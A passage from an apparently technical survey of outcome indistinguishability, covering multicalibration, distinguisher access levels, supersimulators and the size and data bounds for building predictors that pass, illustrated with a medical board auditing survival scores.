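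Guaranteeing only good decisions requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, each file holds a list of yes-or-no facts, all combinations are equally common, and a patient survives exactly when the number of yeses is odd. Each rule may read one fact, which alone doesn't help predict survival. A score of 50% for everyone therefore does as well as any of these rules, for every convex loss that changes at a bounded rate. Raising the survivors' scores to 100% moves them towards the truth, which can't increase the loss, so the new program is still an omnipredictor. But its average score is 75% when only half of the patients survive, so a distinguisher that repeats the outcome has an advantage of 1/4.

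Calibrated multiaccuracy is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy. The known methods alternate between correcting group averages and recalibrating the scores, and each step moves the predictor closer to p* in squared distance. For the 200 patients with and without the marker, recalibrating the 0-or-1 scores gives everyone a score of 50%. Correcting the averages then gives carriers 75% and non-carriers 25%, and these scores are both calibrated and multiaccurate.

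Most of the computation goes into calls to a weak learner, a routine that finds a rule correlated with given labels whenever the class contains a good enough one. If the rules it returns have correlation at least σ, multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy each take on the order of 1/σ² calls, while the comparable bound for multicalibration is 1/(α²σ⁴). With α = σ = 0.1, that is about a hundred calls for each of the first two and a million for multicalibration. These are upper bounds for the best methods known when the paper appeared, so the real gap may be smaller.

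The amount of data that calibrated multiaccuracy needs depends on how calibration is measured. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that it takes more data than loss outcome indistinguishability when the measure is expected calibration error. Casacuberta and colleagues (2026) point out that this holds only for that measure, and that a weaker form of calibration reaches the optimal rate.

### Limiting how the distinguisher uses the score

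Running the two checks separately still misses errors that a board with sample access would find. Take 400 patients with two possible scores:

| | Score 30% | Score 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 smokers | 50 of 100 survived | 50 of 100 survived |
| 200 non-smokers | 10 of 100 survived | 90 of 100 survived |

Of the 200 patients with a score of 30%, 60 survive, and of the 200 with a score of 70%, 140 survive. Smokers and non-smokers both have an average score of 50%, and half of each group survive. The program is therefore calibrated overall and multiaccurate for both groups, but a smoker's score is unrelated to her chance of survival. A distinguisher with sample access can have an advantage of 0.2.

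*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) defines a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The distinguisher's weight is a group's indicator times a polynomial in the score. At degree 1 the polynomial is a constant, which gives multiaccuracy. At degree 2 it may be linear, at degree 3 quadratic, and so on. For example, if the group is smokers and the polynomial is the score itself, the distinguisher answers 1 with probability equal to the score when a smoker survived. In the table, the average among smokers of the score times the error is (0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2)/2 = −0.04. Smokers are half of all patients, so the advantage is 0.02.

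Degree 2 is already enough to prevent overconfidence within a group. With zero tolerance, the errors in the group average zero and are uncorrelated with the scores. Since p* is the score plus the error, within the group

variance of p* = variance of the scores + variance of the errors.

The scores can't vary more than the true probabilities do. In the table, smokers get scores of 30% or 70%, but their survival rate is 50% at both scores. The example shows that a multiaccurate program can be overconfident in this way even if it is globally calibrated.

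Errors that follow a curve can still go undetected. Suppose that equal numbers of smokers have scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, and that 40%, 30% and 80% of them survive. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which add up to zero, as do their products with the scores. The program therefore passes at degree 2 for smokers. Weighting by the square of the score detects the problem, but the average weighted error among smokers is only about 0.003, compared with 0.13 for a distinguisher that may weight each score freely. Catching such errors with polynomials can therefore require a very small tolerance. If a program uses only m different scores, polynomials of degree m − 1 can take any values at those scores, so with zero tolerance they enforce full multicalibration.

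*Low-Degree Multicalibration* reports that learning a low-degree multicalibrated predictor is more efficient than learning a fully multicalibrated one, by polynomial factors in 1/α for yes-or-no outcomes. For a checker mainly concerned with overconfidence in particular groups, it is reasonable to stop at degree 2.

### Outcomes with more than two values

For a yes-or-no outcome, one probability specifies the whole distribution. If the program predicts how many years a patient will live, one number is not enough. An expected survival of six years fits both a patient who will live exactly six years and one who has equal chances of living two years or ten. Simulating an outcome requires the whole distribution. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines four versions of outcome indistinguishability that handle this differently.

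In the most demanding version, generative indistinguishability, the program outputs a complete distribution for every patient. The distinguisher sees that distribution, the patient's file, and an outcome that is either real or drawn from the distribution. The paper gives a learning method for large discrete sets of outcomes, but its efficiency depends heavily on how the program represents its distributions.

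In parametric indistinguishability, the program reports only a few parameters of a fixed family, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution. No program can pass if the distribution of Nature's outcomes is too far from that family. Suppose that every patient has equal chances of living two years or ten, so that the mean is 6 and the variance 16. A normal distribution with these parameters gives a probability of about 38% to survival of between four and eight years, which never occurs. A distinguisher that answers 1 for survival in that range has an advantage of about 0.38.

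A program may instead report only summary statistics, with no claim about the rest of the distribution. Existential indistinguishability requires that at least one model with the reported statistics for every patient produces outcomes that pass against the whole class. The program doesn't have to supply this model. Oblivious indistinguishability doesn't require such a model to exist, but it allows only distinguishers whose probability of answering 1 depends on the outcome's distribution solely through the reported statistics. For example, if survival is at most 20 years and the program reports means, a distinguisher may answer 1 with probability equal to the years survived divided by 20. It may not test whether the patient lived past ten years, because two distributions with the same mean can give different probabilities of answering 1. This restriction makes the oblivious version strictly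 weaker than the existential one.

For suitable statistics, passing against oblivious distinguishers is again equivalent to multicalibration, up to a constant factor in the tolerance. The variance needs extra care because a group's variance can exceed its members' own variances. If half of a group will live exactly two years and the other half exactly ten, each patient's own variance is 0, but the variance across the group is 16. A program that correctly reports 0 for everyone would fail a comparison with the group's variance.

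The solution is to compare only patients with the same predicted mean. If that mean μ is right for all of them, the variance is the average of (years − μ)², and averages over patients combine without this distortion. Jung and colleagues used this step in 2021 to define multicalibration for variances and higher moments. *Beyond Bernoulli* shows that, without this step, even existential indistinguishability doesn't guarantee that the reported variances are close to the true ones. A board that audits a program's reported variances therefore has to see the reported means as well.

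## Reading the predictor's program

So far, the medical board has seen at most the scores of the patients in its records. Predictor access also lets the board query the program, and code access lets it read the program's code.

### The program as an input

Write ⟨p⟩ for a description of the predictor's program as a string of n bits. With code access, a distinguisher D takes the file, the outcome and this string. The predictor passes against a class A with tolerance ε if

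| Pr[D(i, o*, ⟨p⟩) = 1] − Pr[D(i, õ, ⟨p⟩) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in A.

The distinguisher does not receive the score p(i). It has to work the score out from the program if it wants to use it.

Dwork and colleagues treat the program as a circuit and describe it by listing each gate's type and the two gates or input bits that feed it. In a predictor with a million gates, naming a gate takes 20 bits, and giving its type takes 4 because there are 16 ways to turn two bits into one. With two inputs and a type, each entry takes 44 bits, so the whole list takes about 5.5 megabytes. In general, a circuit with s gates has a description of length proportional to s·log s.

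To get a score from the list, the distinguisher needs an interpreter called a universal circuit. This fixed circuit takes a description of a circuit and an input, and returns what the described circuit would return. A simple design searches all the earlier values for the two that feed each gate, which takes on the order of s² gates, or a trillion for the million-gate predictor. Dwork and colleagues rely on a known design that needs only s times a power of log s. A distinguisher that contains one copy of it can compute the score of the patient at hand. One that contains q copies can answer q queries for itself, so code access then includes all three lower levels.

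### Why the reader has to grow with the program

A distinguisher of fixed size cannot read all of a long program. Each gate takes two bits, so a distinguisher with 1,000 gates can read at most 2,000 bits of the description. The description of a predictor that passes may be much longer. Even with no access, the general bound on the predictor's size for distinguishers of 1,000 gates and ε = 0.1 is a multiple of 100,000 gates, and a circuit of 100,000 gates has a description of about 3.8 million bits.

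This is why Dwork and colleagues tie the size limit to n, as in the (d + n)^k rule. Their bound on the predictor's size depends on how fast the limit grows with n. If the limit grows more slowly than n, the bound stays polynomial in 1/ε. If it grows slightly faster than n, readers can simulate queries and the bound becomes exponential. If it grows like a power of n, the bound becomes doubly exponential.

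### A program that contains the answers

A board learns nothing from running the code that it couldn't learn from queries, but by reading the code it may find something that never affects a score.

In an invented example, each patient's file has 30 bits, so there are about a billion possible files, all equally common. A separate coin toss fixed the outcome for each file. The predictor gives every patient a score of 1/2, but its program also contains the complete table of outcomes, stored in gates not connected to the output.

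A board with predictor access gets the answer 1/2 to every query, so it has to guess outcomes from the files. The counting argument we used for the coin-tossed scores applies here too, so almost certainly no circuit with up to 500,000 gates has an advantage above 0.1. A board that reads the program can find the table, look up the patient's entry and answer 1 if the entry agrees with the outcome. It answers 1 on every real case and on half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 1/2.

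A one-line program that returns 1/2 computes the same function and contains no table. A distinguisher with predictor access can only query that function, so it cannot tell the two programs apart. A distinguisher with code access reads the programs themselves and objects only to the one with the table.

The example depends on several conditions:

- The reader must not already know the table. Either somebody fixed its procedure before Nature tossed the coins, or it is too small to hold a billion bits.
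- It must be able to reach the right entry. A computer that can jump to any position in memory needs only a 30-bit address. A circuit can't jump, so it needs a wire from every entry, and a simple lookup circuit takes about three billion gates.
- The description must keep the unused gates. If the board first deletes every gate with no path to the output, the table disappears. A builder could prevent this by connecting the table to the score through a condition that no file meets. To remove the table, the board would have to show that no file can ever trigger the condition. Deciding whether some file does is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

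With 100-bit files, the table would need about 10^30 entries, but a program can contain a shorter description of the outcomes. Dwork and Tankala note that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's functions, which circuits of s gates can't predict, may be polynomials whose degree grows with s. If such a polynomial determines who survives, a program can return 1/2 for everyone and store the coefficients in unused gates. A distinguisher that reads the program and has somewhat more than d·s gates can then evaluate the polynomial on the patient's file and compare the result with the outcome.

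### A large enough distinguisher needs no access

The description ⟨p⟩ is the same for every patient and every outcome, so a circuit can have it built in as a constant.

Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a result about queries. Suppose the board may query the program for as long as it likes, but only before the patient's file arrives. It then loses access and keeps a note of t bits. When the case comes, the board sees the file, the outcome, the score and its note. For each of the 2^t possible notes, there is a distinguisher with sample access that has the note built in and needs no extra gates. One of these distinguishers has the board's actual note, so a predictor that passes against all of them also passes against the board, however long the board spent on its queries.

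The paper calls this the lunchtime version, after a type of attack in cryptography. It shows that queries help the board more than sample access does only if the board can choose them after seeing the case, for example to ask about similar patients.

The argument doesn't depend on how the board produced its note, so it also covers a board that studied the code. The note can even be the entire program. If a code reader has S gates, fixing its n description bits to those of the predictor under audit gives a circuit with at most S gates that takes only the file and the outcome. If the class contains all circuits with up to S gates, a predictor passes with code access exactly when it passes with no access.

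A small code reader can therefore be weaker than a distinguisher that sees a single score. The always-certain predictor for fair-coin patients, whose scores circuits of s gates can't predict, is again an example. With sample access, one gate was enough to expose it. A code reader with s gates has almost no advantage, because it has too few gates to run the program and so does no better than a circuit with no access. Queries are valuable to small distinguishers because each one counts as a single gate, however large the predictor is.

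The hard-wiring argument also shows that when the class contains all circuits up to the size limit, the length of a program determines the result. Suppose the rule allows readers with up to (d + n)² gates. The one-line program has a description of perhaps 100 bits, so its readers have at most 130² = 16,900 gates, and it passes with ε = 0.1. The program with the table has a description of more than a billion bits, so its readers may have 10^18 gates, and it fails. It would also fail if the builder replaced the table with a billion meaningless bits, because a circuit that large can contain Nature's table itself.

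The program's contents matter when the class of distinguishers is narrower. A real board writes its procedure before it knows the outcomes, so the procedure can't contain Nature's table by luck. The board gains an advantage of 1/2 from the program that contains the table and none from the program that contains meaningless bits.

In the circuit setting, a distinguisher large enough to contain the predictor can compute the score and run its own queries, so it doesn't need to be given any access. Dwork and Tankala point out that a predictor that fools circuits slightly larger than itself is therefore close to calibrated once its scores are rounded to multiples of ε, because such circuits can compute the score and check it against outcomes. If the predictor also fools circuits somewhat larger than q times its own size, it fools distinguishers that make q queries.

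### Predictors that fool distinguishers larger than themselves

As we saw, some predictors pass against circuits much larger than themselves, if the predictor's size may depend on Nature. The 2021 construction for code access already implied this. It allows code readers with (d + n)^k gates, where n is the length of the predictor's description in bits. This length is greater than the number of gates in the predictor. A circuit with no access to the predictor is a code reader that ignores the code, so the predictor also passes against no-access circuits whose size is the kth power of its own.

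Dwork and Tankala observe in *Supersimulators* that the 2021 paper did not point this out or explore its consequences. They call such predictors supersimulators and define them without reference to code. In the later property-testing paper, they also credit a related 2018 result from research on how two parties can agree on a secret key.

The proof starts with the predictor that gives everyone 1/2 and a rule for how much larger the distinguishers may be. The rule might allow S^100 gates against a predictor with S gates. It then repeats these steps:

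1. Look for a distinguisher within the current limit whose advantage is above ε. If there is none, the predictor is finished.
2. Otherwise, take that distinguisher's weight on each patient, which lies between −1 and 1, with the sign that makes it agree with the predictor's errors on average.
3. Add ε times the weight to each patient's score, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Count the gates of the corrected predictor, which now contains the distinguisher, and raise the limit accordingly.

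The limit may rise enormously at each round, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. It does because every correction moves the scores closer to Nature's probabilities. Consider the average of (p*(i) − p(i))², which is at most 1/4 when every score is 1/2. A correction lowers it by at least 2ε·ε, from the correlation between the weight and the errors, and raises it by at most ε², from the size of the step. The net drop is at least ε², or three quarters of that after allowing for rounding. There can be at most

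(1/4) / (3ε²/4) = 1/(3ε²)

corrections, which is 33 when ε = 0.1.

The number of corrections doesn't depend on Nature or on how large the distinguishers have become. With the S^100 rule, each correction raises the predictor's size to roughly its hundredth power. After 33 corrections the size is at most about d^(100^33), or d^(10^66), and nobody could build a predictor that large.

The argument also shows why the hard functions of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan don't rule out supersimulators. A predictor with about d·s gates can reproduce their function exactly, so it passes against every distinguisher. The construction above would fail only if Nature allowed a large gain in accuracy at every round, and at most 33 such gains are possible. A third argument against supersimulators, from 2018, applies only to predictors that use the distinguishers as black boxes.

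*Supersimulators* draws a comparison with earlier work on neural networks, which showed that minimising squared error over all networks of a given size produces multicalibrated scores, except at a limited number of unlucky sizes. The intuition is similar in that accuracy can't improve by a large amount many times as size increases.

Dwork and Tankala also use a technique from graph theory to give a version in which the tolerance shrinks as the predictor grows. They build a series of calibrated predictors, each of which has to fool distinguishers much larger than the predictor before it, with a tolerance that depends on that earlier predictor's size. The average squared error lies between 0 and 1, so it can drop by more than α at most 1/α times, and two consecutive predictors in the series must therefore have almost the same accuracy.

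Although equally accurate predictors can disagree about individual patients, the average squared difference between these two is at most α plus a multiple of the tolerance, because the later one is calibrated and also passes when the earlier one serves as a distinguisher. The earlier predictor therefore also fools distinguishers much larger than itself, whose advantage is on the order of √α when the tolerance is negligible. The first version of the paper had the cube root of α. With α = 0.01 and the constants ignored, the bound improves from 0.22 to 0.1.

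### What supersimulators have been used for

Dwork and Tankala apply them to property testing, the study of what can be learned about an unknown yes-or-no function from a small random sample. For example, the function could give each possible file its outcome, and the property could be that smokers survive more often than non-smokers. A tester sees m random files with their outcomes. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function has the property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the function would have to change on more than a given fraction of files to have it.

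Blais and Yoshida proved in 2019 that the properties testable with a constant number of samples are, roughly, those that depend only on the function's averages within a fixed number of groups. The smoking example has two groups, but the groups from their proof can be so irregular that finding a file's group takes a number of gates exponential in the file's length.

Dwork and Tankala prove that if an efficient tester exists, the files can be divided into groups that are easy to recognise. If the tester has s gates, a circuit with 2^O(m)·s gates can sort the files into these groups, where O(m) means at most a constant times m. There may be as many as 2^(2^O(m)) groups, so the result is most useful when m is very small.

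The proof replaces the tester with a simplified one, which serves as the predictor. The simplified tester has to accept about as often as the original does, whichever function supplied the outcomes. The distinguishers check whether all m outcomes agree with some candidate function. An earlier step shows that fairly simple candidates are enough, but these can still be slightly larger than the two testers. The simplified tester therefore has to fool distinguishers slightly larger than itself. A supersimulator provides this guarantee, which ordinary constructions don't.

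Supersimulators also apply to a second problem, which we can describe with two hospitals. Someone picks one of them at random and shows us k of its patients, and we want to know how well a circuit of limited size can guess which hospital it was. Suppose a predictor gives each patient a probability of coming from the second hospital. One way to combine the evidence is to multiply the k scores, multiply the k values of one minus the score, and guess the second hospital if the first product is larger.

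This guesser contains k copies of the predictor. The proof therefore needs a predictor that fools circuits about k times its own size.

The aim is to replace each hospital with a simplified stand-in, so that the best guess about the stand-ins with unlimited computation is about as good as the best guess about the real hospitals with limited computation. Earlier results bounded the two sides using circuits of different sizes. With ordinary calibrated predictors, Dwork and Tankala reduce the larger size to roughly k·s/ε², while the smaller is s. With supersimulators, the same size works for both sides. That size depends on the two hospitals and is between s and k^O(1/ε²) times s.

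### Whether reading is harder to withstand than querying

The known constructions produce longer programs for predictors that must withstand distinguishers that read the program than for those that must withstand only queries. A distinguisher that makes q queries amounts to a circuit with q copies of the predictor, so each correction multiplies the predictor's size by a factor proportional to q. When distinguishers read the program and have (d + n)^k gates, each correction raises the size to a power that grows with k.

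These sizes are upper bounds, and a better construction might give smaller predictors at either level. Dwork and colleagues prove, under assumptions about which computations are hard, that some predictors have to be large. They state those theorems for distinguishers that make queries, but the theorems extend to code readers large enough to run the program, because such a reader can answer its own queries. Since the theorems apply to both levels, they don't show that a predictor needs a longer program to withstand code readers than to withstand queries.

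## How a predictor is built to pass, and how large it becomes

Dwork and colleagues use a procedure they call Algorithm 1 at all four access levels, and the corrections that lead to a supersimulator are a variant of it. A single proof shows that Algorithm 1 stops after a limited number of corrections, whatever the distinguishers may see. But the distinguishers' access determines how many gates each correction adds. For ε = 0.1, the resulting bounds on the predictor's size range from a hundred times the size of a distinguisher to numbers with billions of digits.

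### The algorithm

The algorithm differs from the construction of supersimulators only in the size of its corrections. It starts with a score of 1/2 for everyone and corrects the predictor as long as some distinguisher has an advantage above ε. The advantage is the absolute value of Δ, the rate at which the distinguisher answers 1 on real outcomes minus its rate on outcomes simulated from the current predictor. The algorithm adds Δ/2 times the distinguisher's weight to each patient's score, instead of ε times the weight, and again cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

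In the genetic marker example, half the patients are carriers, who each have a 75% chance of survival, and everyone else has a 25% chance. Take ε = 0.1 and a distinguisher that answers 1 when a carrier survived or a non-carrier died, which happens in 75% of real cases. At the start every simulated outcome is a fair coin toss, so the distinguisher answers 1 in 50% of simulated cases and its advantage Δ is 0.25. Its weight is +1 on carriers and −1 on the others, so the first update raises the carriers' score by 0.125 to 62.5% and lowers the others' to 37.5%. Δ is now 0.125, which is still above ε. The second update gives 68.75% and 31.25% and reduces Δ to 0.0625. If the class contains only distinguishers that use the marker, none has a larger advantage and the algorithm stops. Each score is still 6.25 percentage points from the true probability, which the tolerance allows.

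### Why it stops

The proof for supersimulators also works here. It tracks the average squared error, the average of (p\*(i) − p(i))², which is at most 1/4 at the start. With a step of Δ/2, the correlation between the weight and the errors lowers this average by Δ², and the size of the step raises it by at most Δ²/4. Cutting off scores outside the range from 0 to 1 never increases the error, because p\*(i) lies inside that range. Each update therefore lowers the average by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4, so there are again at most 1/(3ε²) updates, or 33 when ε = 0.1.

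Dwork and colleagues use a cruder starting value of 1 instead of 1/4, which gives a maximum of 133 updates, but both bounds are on the order of 1/ε². With the starting value of 1/4, a step of Δ instead of Δ/2 would remove at least Δ² per update and reduce the maximum to 25. In the marker example, the larger step would have reached 75% and 25% in one update.

The builder can't compute the average squared error, because p\* is unknown, but can track the Brier score, which is the average of (o\* − p(i))² over real outcomes. This score exceeds the average squared error by the average of p\*(i)·(1 − p\*(i)), which is the same for every predictor, so each update lowers both by the same amount. The Brier score also helps a builder who already has a model, since the algorithm can start from any predictor. A model with a Brier score of 0.15 has an average squared error of at most 0.15, so it needs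 at most 20 updates.

### Queries to an unfinished predictor

The algorithm may look circular when distinguishers can query the predictor, because we have to run the distinguishers to build the predictor, and to run them we need a predictor that can answer their queries.

The algorithm avoids circularity by answering all queries in a round from the current predictor. If a distinguisher queries the score for the same woman with a smaller tumour in round 5, it receives the round 5 predictor's score. With that predictor fixed, the distinguisher's weight on each patient is an ordinary function of the file, so the calculation above applies without change. A code reader likewise receives the description of the current predictor.

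After the update, the program may give a different answer about the smaller tumour, so the distinguisher may behave differently. It can lose its advantage in round 5 and regain it in round 9. The proof doesn't require old corrections to last, because it measures progress by the distance to p\*, which falls at every update regardless of which distinguisher caused it. When the algorithm stops, no distinguisher that queries the current predictor has an advantage above ε, which is the definition of passing with predictor access.

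The finished predictor has to contain its earlier versions. To compute a score after the round-5 update, for example, it has to run the round-5 distinguisher, whose queries must go to the predictor as it was before that update.

### What each update adds

Let s be the number of gates in a distinguisher. Each update runs the distinguisher twice, once with each outcome, to compute the update's weight. It also multiplies, adds and cuts off the result, which Dwork and colleagues assume takes at most s gates in total. If the distinguisher has no access to the predictor, each update therefore adds at most 3s gates.

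Sample access gives the same size bound as no access. The distinguisher needs the patient's current score, which the circuit has already computed and can pass on by a wire. Starting from at most s gates, 33 updates give at most 100s gates, and in general the size is O(s/ε²). Sample access can make the circuit slower, though, because each distinguisher has to wait for the score that the previous update produced. With no access, the circuit can run all the distinguishers in parallel.

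Dwork and Tankala cite a 2018 proof that a no-access predictor must call on the order of 1/ε² distinguishers if it uses them only as black boxes. Algorithm 1 is therefore within a constant factor of the best such method. They also note that all known constructions of multicalibrated predictors take s/ε^c gates with c above 2. For example, c is 4 if the error at a score may exceed ε only for a share ε of patients. One way to derive the 4 is to require an average error of at most ε² across scores. Then at most a share ε of patients can have a score with error above ε, and replacing ε with ε² in s/ε² gives s/ε⁴.

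Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, extend the sample-access result to outcomes with L possible values. The predictor gives each patient L probabilities, and the distinguisher sees all of them. The predictor's size still grows polynomially with L. Hu and Vadhan also prove that the complexity of a fully multicalibrated predictor has to grow exponentially with L, even against a single, very simple distinguisher. With ten possible outcomes and probabilities in whole percentages, there are about four trillion possible predictions, and multicalibration sets a requirement for each of them. A small distinguisher that sees the prediction can't treat four trillion cases separately, so building a predictor that passes it is much easier.

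With predictor access, the distinguisher may ask about a patient other than the one at hand. The circuit hasn't computed that patient's score, so each query takes a fresh copy of the whole predictor. An update runs the distinguisher twice, and the queries may depend on the outcome, so it needs 2q copies for q queries. One more copy supplies the current score. If S_t is the predictor's size after t updates, then

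S_(t+1) ≤ 3s + (2q + 1)·S_t.

Each update therefore multiplies the size by about 2q + 1, so after O(1/ε²) updates the size is s·q^O(1/ε²). This form assumes q ≥ 2, because with one query the size can still triple at each update. The table lists the sizes given by the recurrences for q = 10, in multiples of s.

| Updates | Sample access | Predictor access, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 507 |
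| 5 | 16 | 4.7 million |
| 10 | 31 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 33 | 100 | 5 × 10^43 |

For ε = 0.1 and distinguishers with s = 1,000 gates, the bound on the predictor's size is 100,000 gates with sample access and 5 × 10^46 with predictor access. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the maximum number of updates to 133. The sample-access bound then quadruples to 400 × s, while the predictor-access bound grows to about 10^176 × s.

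The gate count measures the work needed to compute one score. The program's text can be much shorter, because a programmer could write each distinguisher once and let it call the earlier predictor as a subroutine. Each update would add about one distinguisher to the text, but it would still multiply the running time by about 21.

All these figures are upper bounds from one construction, and only a lower bound could show that a predictor must be nearly this large. The predictor may be smaller if the algorithm stops early, as it did after two updates with the marker, or if a better circuit shares work between copies. For short files, a lookup table is smaller than the bound. A table that lists the true probability for every possible d-bit file passes at every level, and looking up an entry takes on the order of 2^d gates, which is fewer than 5 × 10^46 when d is below about 150.

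### Distinguishers that read the program

With code access, the distinguisher's size may depend on n, the length of the predictor's description. For a predictor with S gates, n is proportional to S·log S. Each update adds about two distinguishers of up to the size currently allowed, which lengthens the predictor's description and so allows the next distinguisher to be larger. Dwork and colleagues work out three cases.

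In the first (Theorem 5.7), distinguishers may have s + (n/log n)^a gates, where a is a constant below 1. These readers are too small to read all of a long program. An update adds a multiple of s + S^a, which is a smaller and smaller fraction of S as the predictor grows. After t updates the size is therefore on the order of s·t^(1/(1−a)), and the final bound is

O(s·(1/ε)^(2/(1−a))).

At a = 0 this is the no-access bound. At a = 1/2 it is s/ε⁴, or 10,000·s for ε = 0.1 if we ignore the constant. At a = 0.9 the exponent of 1/ε is 20. The bound is polynomial in 1/ε for each fixed a, but it grows quickly as the readers approach the size at which they can read everything.

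The next case (Theorem 5.9) covers readers that can run the program. A universal circuit evaluates a program with S gates using S·(log S)^c gates, for some constant c. To answer q of its own queries, a reader needs s + q·S·(log S)^c gates. The printed theorem leaves out the factor q when it states how large the readers may be, although its bound on the predictor contains q and its proof uses the larger readers. With the factor restored, the predictor's size is at most

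s · q^O(1/ε²) · (1/ε)^O(1/ε²) · (log(s·q))^O(1/ε²).

The factor q^O(1/ε²) is the same as with predictor access, and the other two factors come from interpreting the program. Each update multiplies the size by roughly q·(log S)^c instead of q, and log S grows each time.

Dwork and colleagues call the overhead of interpreting the program mild. That is reasonable for a single run, or when q is much larger than both 1/ε and log s, but for small q the overhead compounds with each update. Suppose that running a program with S gates takes exactly S·log₂ S gates, and take s = 1,000, q = 10 and ε = 0.1 as before. After 33 updates, the predictor has about 10^116 gates, compared with 5 × 10^46 when queries go directly to the predictor.

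In the last case (Theorem 5.10), readers may have (s + n)^k gates for a constant k, so they can do much more with the program than run it. Each update now raises the predictor's size to a power. The proof uses the power 2k to allow for the logarithm in n, so the exponent after t updates is (2k)^t. The final bound is s^(2^O(1/ε²)), which is doubly exponential in 1/ε. The O absorbs the constant k. For predictors that fool distinguishers of S^k gates, Dwork and Tankala restate the bound with k visible, as d^(k^O(1/ε²)).

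Even when k = 2, the size squares at every update if we ignore the logarithm, and 33 squarings turn 1,000 into a number with about 26 billion digits. A table of all possible files is smaller than the construction's bound unless the files are longer than about 86 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes.

### From existence to learning

The size bounds show that a suitable predictor exists for every Nature. Finding one requires records of real patients and a way to search the class of distinguishers.

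The builder uses the records to estimate how often each distinguisher answers 1 on real outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes on the order of log(|A|)/ε² records to estimate this within a multiple of ε for every distinguisher, where |A| is the number of distinguishers. The builder corrects the predictor because a distinguisher stood out in these records, perhaps partly by chance, so a fair test of the corrected predictor needs new records. With fresh records for each of O(1/ε²) rounds, the total is on the order of log(|A|/ε)/ε⁴.

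Suppose there are a million distinguishers, ε = 0.1, and we want 99% confidence in the whole run. Suppose also that files without outcomes are plentiful, so we can ignore the number needed to estimate the simulated rates. If every estimate has to be within 0.01, each check takes about 115,000 records with outcomes. To allow for estimation errors, the builder should update the predictor whenever an estimated advantage exceeds 0.09, which raises the maximum number of updates from 33 to 48. The run then takes up to 49 checks and 5.6 million records with outcomes.

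With a trillion distinguishers, each check would take only about 60% more records. But the class of all circuits with 1,000 gates is far larger. Describing one such circuit takes about 24,000 bits, so the natural logarithm of the number of circuits is about 17,000, and a check takes about 80 million records.

Access does not appear in the formula, so the builder needs no more records for a million distinguishers that may each make ten queries than for a million with no access. In the worst case, the builder could therefore have enough data for a predictor that is far too large to run. The builder does need more records when the rule lets distinguishers grow with the program, because there are more large circuits than small ones.

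Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, reduced the number of records needed by reusing them. To do this safely, they used differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. The noise keeps a correction from depending too closely on accidents in the data.

### The search for a distinguisher

Before each update, the builder has to search the class for a distinguisher with a large enough advantage. The search is easy for a million distinguishers but impossible for the 2^24,000 or so circuits with 1,000 gates, unless the class has some structure to exploit.

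Even the first check is difficult. Every score is 1/2, so a simulated outcome agrees with any given rule half the time. A distinguisher that answers 1 when the outcome agrees with a rule has Δ equal to the rule's accuracy on real patients minus 1/2. To decide whether the constant predictor passes, the builder has to find out whether any rule in the class is right more than half the time on real outcomes. Finding the best rule in a class when none need be perfect is called agnostic learning, and it is known to be hard even for simple classes.

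Suppose that each patient's file lists 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and that survival depends on a secret subset of them. The patient has a 90% chance of survival if the number of yeses in the subset is odd, and a 10% chance otherwise. A distinguisher with the subset built in needs at most 1,000 gates to count the yeses and compare the result with the outcome. Its first Δ is 0.4, which moves the scores to 70% and 30%. Its next is 0.2, which moves them to 80% and 20%, where its advantage is no longer above 0.1. A predictor with at most 7,000 gates therefore passes against all distinguishers of that size. But there are 2^1,000 possible subsets, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one from noisy outcomes.

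Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that searching for a violated multiaccuracy or multicalibration condition requires agnostic learning in general. They also proved the converse, that if a class of groups allows efficient agnostic learning, builders can efficiently learn a predictor multicalibrated for it. Dwork and colleagues hope similar methods will help with structured classes of distinguishers, but they don't prove this for predictor access or code access. At those levels, the rules to search also change every round because they depend on the current predictor.

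### Data needed without access to the predictor

The logarithm of |A| can greatly overstate the number of records a builder needs. For example, a class might contain one distinguisher for every possible age cut-off, each answering 1 when a patient is above that age and survived. If age can take any value, the class is infinite, and so is the logarithm. But the class is simple, because no cut-off includes a younger patient while excluding an older one.

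For distinguishers with no access, *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* replaces the logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension and proves a matching lower bound. This dimension is the size of the largest set of patients on which the class can produce every pattern of high and low weights, with a fixed margin between high and low. For the age cut-offs it is 1, because they can produce only three of the four patterns on two patients of different ages.

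This result covers builders who know nothing about Nature in advance. The paper also studies builders who know how common each file is and have a list of predictors that includes p\*. The number of records they need then depends on the list and the distinguishers together. Suppose that every predictor on the list predicts that patients in one half of the population will die, but the predictions for the other half can be anything. If the distinguishers examine only the first half, every predictor on the list passes and the builder needs no data. If they examine only the second half, the builder has to learn p\* there. The two classes of distinguishers are equally complex when considered without the list.

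Metric entropy measures this interaction. Two predictors are close if no distinguisher in the class can tell their outcomes apart with much advantage. The metric entropy is the logarithm of the number of predictors needed to have one close to every predictor on the list. It determines the number of records up to factors polynomial in 1/ε. Swapping the roles of predictors and distinguishers gives an equivalent answer.

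The learning method uses the swapped version. It picks a small set of representative distinguishers, estimates how often each outputs 1 on real outcomes, and looks for a predictor on the list that reproduces those rates. The more obvious method, which shortens the list of predictors and picks the one that fits best, can need more records.

All this assumes that p\* is on the list. If it isn't, the builder can only try to do about as well as the best predictor listed, and the paper proves that this can take far more data. In ordinary classification, by contrast, the same measure of complexity governs the amount of data needed in both cases.

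### Data needed for multicalibration

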